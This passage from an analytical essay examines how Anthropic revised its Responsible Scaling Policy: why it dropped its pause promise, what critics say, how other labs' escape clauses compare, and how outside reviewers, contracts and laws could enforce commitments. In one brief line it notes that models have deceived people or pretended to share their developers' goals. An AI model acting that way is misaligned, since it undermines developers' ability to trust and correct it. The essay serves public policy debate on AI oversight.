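| July 2026 | Ruled that its AI research threshold is not met if overall progress is steady or slowing, however much AI contributes to it |

Some of these changes loosened rules soon after Anthropic had fallen slightly short of them. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer. The new policy doubled the interval between tests and dropped the buffer, which Anthropic said nobody could yet measure precisely.

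None of this changed the central promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened by calling the policy a "public commitment not to train or deploy models" capable of catastrophic harm unless adequate safeguards are in place.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in February 2026, separated what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept its ASL-3 safeguards, but protection against the most capable state hackers became a recommendation for the industry. Williams and Freund describe this as a change of starting point. Anthropic used to start with strong future safeguards, which it could weaken if competitors did not match them. It now starts with weaker ones, which it will strengthen if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

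### When Anthropic still has to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which the company still listed as current on December 2, requires it to delay development or deployment in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, meaning models that cross the company's AI research threshold.

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** It has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk. This duty ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
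- **Every competitor is careful.** Anthropic has strong evidence that all the companies with such models, or about to have them, can make that argument for their own. It must then delay until its safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

Many cases fall between these two situations. If several companies are close together and even one of them cannot show that its models are safe, Anthropic may pause but does not have to. That is probably the most likely case, and also one of the most dangerous. The company concedes that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

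The gap mattered in November 2026, when Anthropic decided that it had met its AI research threshold. Under the old policy, as Karnofsky described it in February, Anthropic would have had to pause or slow down unilaterally if it declared that a model had crossed an earlier form of this threshold. Under the current policy, the decision leads to a pause only if one of the two situations above holds. Amodei says the leading American companies are usually within a few months of each other, so Anthropic could hardly show that no competitor was close. No one has shown that all its competitors can make a strong case for safety, either.

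Anthropic did slow down that month by delaying one training run. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up. A company can therefore hold back without a binding promise. But Anthropic chose when to hold back and for how long, and no outsider could have required it to do more.

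### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

In February, Anthropic gave three reasons for not keeping the promise: its tests had left it unsure of the danger, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a company acting alone could not easily meet the requirements for the most capable models. It could have kept the promise by defining those requirements so loosely that it would always meet them, but it thought this would defeat their purpose. It also argued that if careful developers paused and others did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

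Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, adds that the strict promise put honest testing at risk. A finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have badly damaged the company, with little benefit to the public. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the dangerous abilities, or that the safeguards would be strong enough in time. Karnofsky thinks Anthropic did not make unreasonable judgments, but that the pressure would have grown as models improved.

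This argument splits follow-through into two steps. The developer first has to admit that the trigger has fired, and then it has to act:

k = chance of admitting it × chance of acting after admitting it

Suppose, with invented numbers, that when the trigger fires, a developer under a strict promise admits it 60 percent of the time and, after admitting it, acts 90 percent of the time. Its k is 54 percent. Under a milder promise, the developer might admit it 95 percent of the time and then act 60 percent of the time, so its k would be 57 percent. The milder promise would protect people slightly better, even though the developer would openly break it more often. Both values of k are far below the 98 percent at which preparing becomes better than acting now.

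Karnofsky also doubts that a lone pause would do much good at present. It might make Anthropic look alarmist and help its rivals recruit staff and raise money. A pause could be right in some future situation, but Karnofsky has little confidence that anyone can describe that situation in advance. McGrath and colleagues said something similar about business projects. Karnofsky wanted to make the change well before the promise began to bind, because dropping it at the last moment would have taught other companies that they can scrap commitments when they become inconvenient.

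Williams and Freund reached a similar view after a negative first reaction. They think Anthropic had three choices: pause and fall behind, keep the promise and use the exception, or drop the promise openly, as it did. Using the exception would have tempted it to claim that its models added little to the danger from other developers' models. They prefer that Anthropic dropped the promise openly, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. But they believe dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a credible alarm, and they do not expect the same reaction to a report in which a company calls the risk too high and goes ahead anyway.

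### What the critics say

Critics of the change reply that a promise binds nobody if its author can rewrite it. The old policy seemed to set out exactly when Anthropic would pause, but critics think it left out the condition that turned out to matter most, that the company's leaders would still have to think a pause was a good idea. One critic recalls Anthropic employees describing the policy more than a dozen times as binding the company to the mast. Another thinks people chose careers partly because of it.

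Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving this impression, but points out that the company always kept the right to revise the policy. He has also seen few specific accounts of who promised what to whom. The critics answer that if the pause had always depended on what rivals did, Anthropic could have said so plainly. Anthropic did state this condition from October 2024, though in a footnote.

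The critics seem right about what the wording led people to expect, and Karnofsky may still be right that keeping to it would have done little good. The argument about pressure on the tests is less decisive than it looks, because that pressure arises from having the company that would have to pause also judge whether the trigger has been reached. If someone else judged that, much of the pressure would ease and the pause could stay in place.

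One proposed response to shifting thresholds is to make retroactive if-then commitments. Companies would ask what they would have promised several years ago, before today's models existed, and honor that promise now. Someone writing in 2020 might have wanted a pause if an AI deceived people or pretended to share its developers' goals. Models have since done something like this, so under this proposal companies should pause until safety researchers agree on the right safeguards and the companies have installed them.

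The proposal addresses a real weakness, because people get used to abilities that would once have alarmed them. But nobody knows what companies would have promised in 2020, and anyone reconstructing it today already knows which thresholds would be crossed. An old threshold may also have been wrong, as Anthropic's early one for self-copying models perhaps was. And a company that has dropped a written promise is unlikely to honor a hypothetical one. A more modest version might work better, in which a developer that changes a threshold keeps testing against the old one and publishes the results, so that outsiders can see what the change allowed.

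On November 18, 2026, a group of researchers and public figures issued a joint statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". They accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited its decision to drop the pause, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark, who chairs the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, as well as people who want AI to develop faster. By November 24 the organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures.

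Anthropic's published answer on the pause is the argument about rivals, which it repeats in its current policy. Amodei announced the delayed training run twelve days after the statement but did not present it as a reply. The statement suggests that B, the penalty for breaking a promise, is above zero. But most of that penalty came nine months after the company dropped the promise, and it has not been enough to make the company restore it.

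### Escape clauses at other companies

By early 2026, 11 other companies had adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's, according to Williams and Freund. The original designers of these policies expected companies to want a way out if rivals ignored the rules. The table compares the designers' suggestion with what three companies wrote.

| Source of the clause | When the developer may relax its safeguards | What it must do in return |
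| --- | --- | --- |
| METR's suggestion, 2023 | Others' progress poses unacceptable risks, and the developer has tried everything else | Tell its staff, board and government that its own work is no longer safe |
| Anthropic, 2024 | A rival has passed a threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards | Press the US government for regulation |
| OpenAI, 2025 | A rival has released or built a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, and OpenAI has confirmed it | Announce the change, avoid meaningfully raising the overall risk, and stay more careful than the rival |
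| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar measures | Nothing specific |

METR's version would be the most embarrassing to use, which is an advantage. A company is less likely to invoke a clause casually if it first has to tell the government that its own models are dangerous. Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea, now thinks this wording was based on an expectation that the evidence of danger would be clearer than it has been.

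OpenAI's version of the clause requires the company to remain more careful than the rival that triggered it. Without this requirement, one careless developer could lower the standard for everyone, because a second company would relax its safeguards in response to the first, and a third in response to the second. The requirement only slows this process, since each company could still choose to be only slightly more careful than the rival it was responding to.

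The evidence required also matters, because outsiders can check whether a rival has released a dangerous model without safeguards but can rarely check whether it is "on track" to build one. A company under commercial pressure will easily believe that a rival is on track.

### Public goals and outside reviewers

Anthropic replaced the pause with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals. Karnofsky thinks the prospect of embarrassment and poor performance reviews can motivate staff nearly as well as the threat of a pause. He compares the new goals to trying for a personal best instead of a world record.

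The early results are encouraging. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its own safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. It aimed to do this by January 1, 2027, with only moderate confidence of success. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company built an automated system and met the goal on October 6. Anthropic also promised to report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and it published the second report in August, about six months after the first.

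These successes show that the company keeps public promises that take money and effort, but they are little evidence that it would keep a promise that meant losing its place in the race. Anthropic also chose the goals and judged for itself whether it had met them, which Williams and Freund call grading its own homework. Williams and Freund suggest firmer promises that the company could still manage, such as a minimum number of staff for the safety goals or a board vote before the release of any model above a certain capability.

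Outside reviewers could make the judgments more independent. Anthropic must commission a public review of a risk report only if the report covers a highly capable model and omits information that an outside researcher would need. Since April, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to represent the public interest in the company's decisions, has been able to demand a review in other cases. The Trust must also approve the reviewers, who must have no financial stake in Anthropic. They see almost everything and may publish their disagreements, but they cannot stop a release.

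The Trust has more power if Anthropic goes ahead largely because other companies' models are just as dangerous. Both the board and the Trust then have to approve the risk report, which is a real check on the excuse a developer will find most tempting.

No similar check applies to changes to the policy itself. The chief executive and the official in charge of the policy propose them, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust, which has no veto. A change can take effect on the day Anthropic publishes it. An easy improvement would be to require notice of, say, six months before any change that weakens a safeguard takes effect. Anthropic could still correct its mistakes, but it could no longer loosen a security requirement shortly before releasing the model that would have to meet it, as it did in May 2025.

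Employees can also help hold a company to its commitments, because breaking one hurts the company only if somebody notices. Anthropic lets its staff report breaches anonymously and does not use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. In July, however, it stopped guaranteeing that all staff with regular clearance would see the full risk reports, and it now guarantees this for at least 200 people.

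### Contracts and laws

A contract can raise B directly. In the earlier example, where a pause costs the developer 100, the developer must stand to lose at least 86 if it goes ahead. It could deposit that sum with an outside body and forfeit it if it continued without the promised safeguards, much like the deposit Tan proposes for countries and companies in a race. The two parties to a contract can usually agree to change it, so the choice of partner matters. A customer waiting for the new model would gladly release the developer from its promise, but an insurer that would have to pay for the damage would not. The contract also needs a trigger clear enough for a court or arbitrator to apply, and few current thresholds are that clear.

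Lowering C increases the net gain from keeping the promise, just as raising B does. A developer that has prepared has only 8 left to pay at the trigger, and its precaution is more likely to be ready in time. For the developer that bears 5 percent of the loss, this raises the net gain from about 4 to about 9. Preparation therefore makes a developer more likely to keep its promise, as well as faster to do so, at least when the precaution is cheap enough to prepare.

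Laws bind a company's rivals too, which a private promise cannot do, and this weakens the main excuse for breaking a commitment. New state laws in California and New York require developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. But Anthropic meets such duties through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, so breaking a promise in its scaling policy would not necessarily break the law. A company that signs the EU code may go ahead with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable, but it largely writes the criteria itself.

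Karnofsky has seen no regulation come close to requiring a pause at a stated level of danger, and expects legislators to require mainly what companies already do. If so, each voluntary pause, besides gaining time, makes a legal requirement look more practical. Williams and Freund think Anthropic's own argument about rivals obliges it to push harder for such rules than it had by March 2026. In the November essay, Amodei proposes principles for legislation and writes that safety depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong. Such a law would still need an official with the authority and evidence to decide when something looks wrong, because a developer that decides for itself can avoid the pause without breaking any rule.
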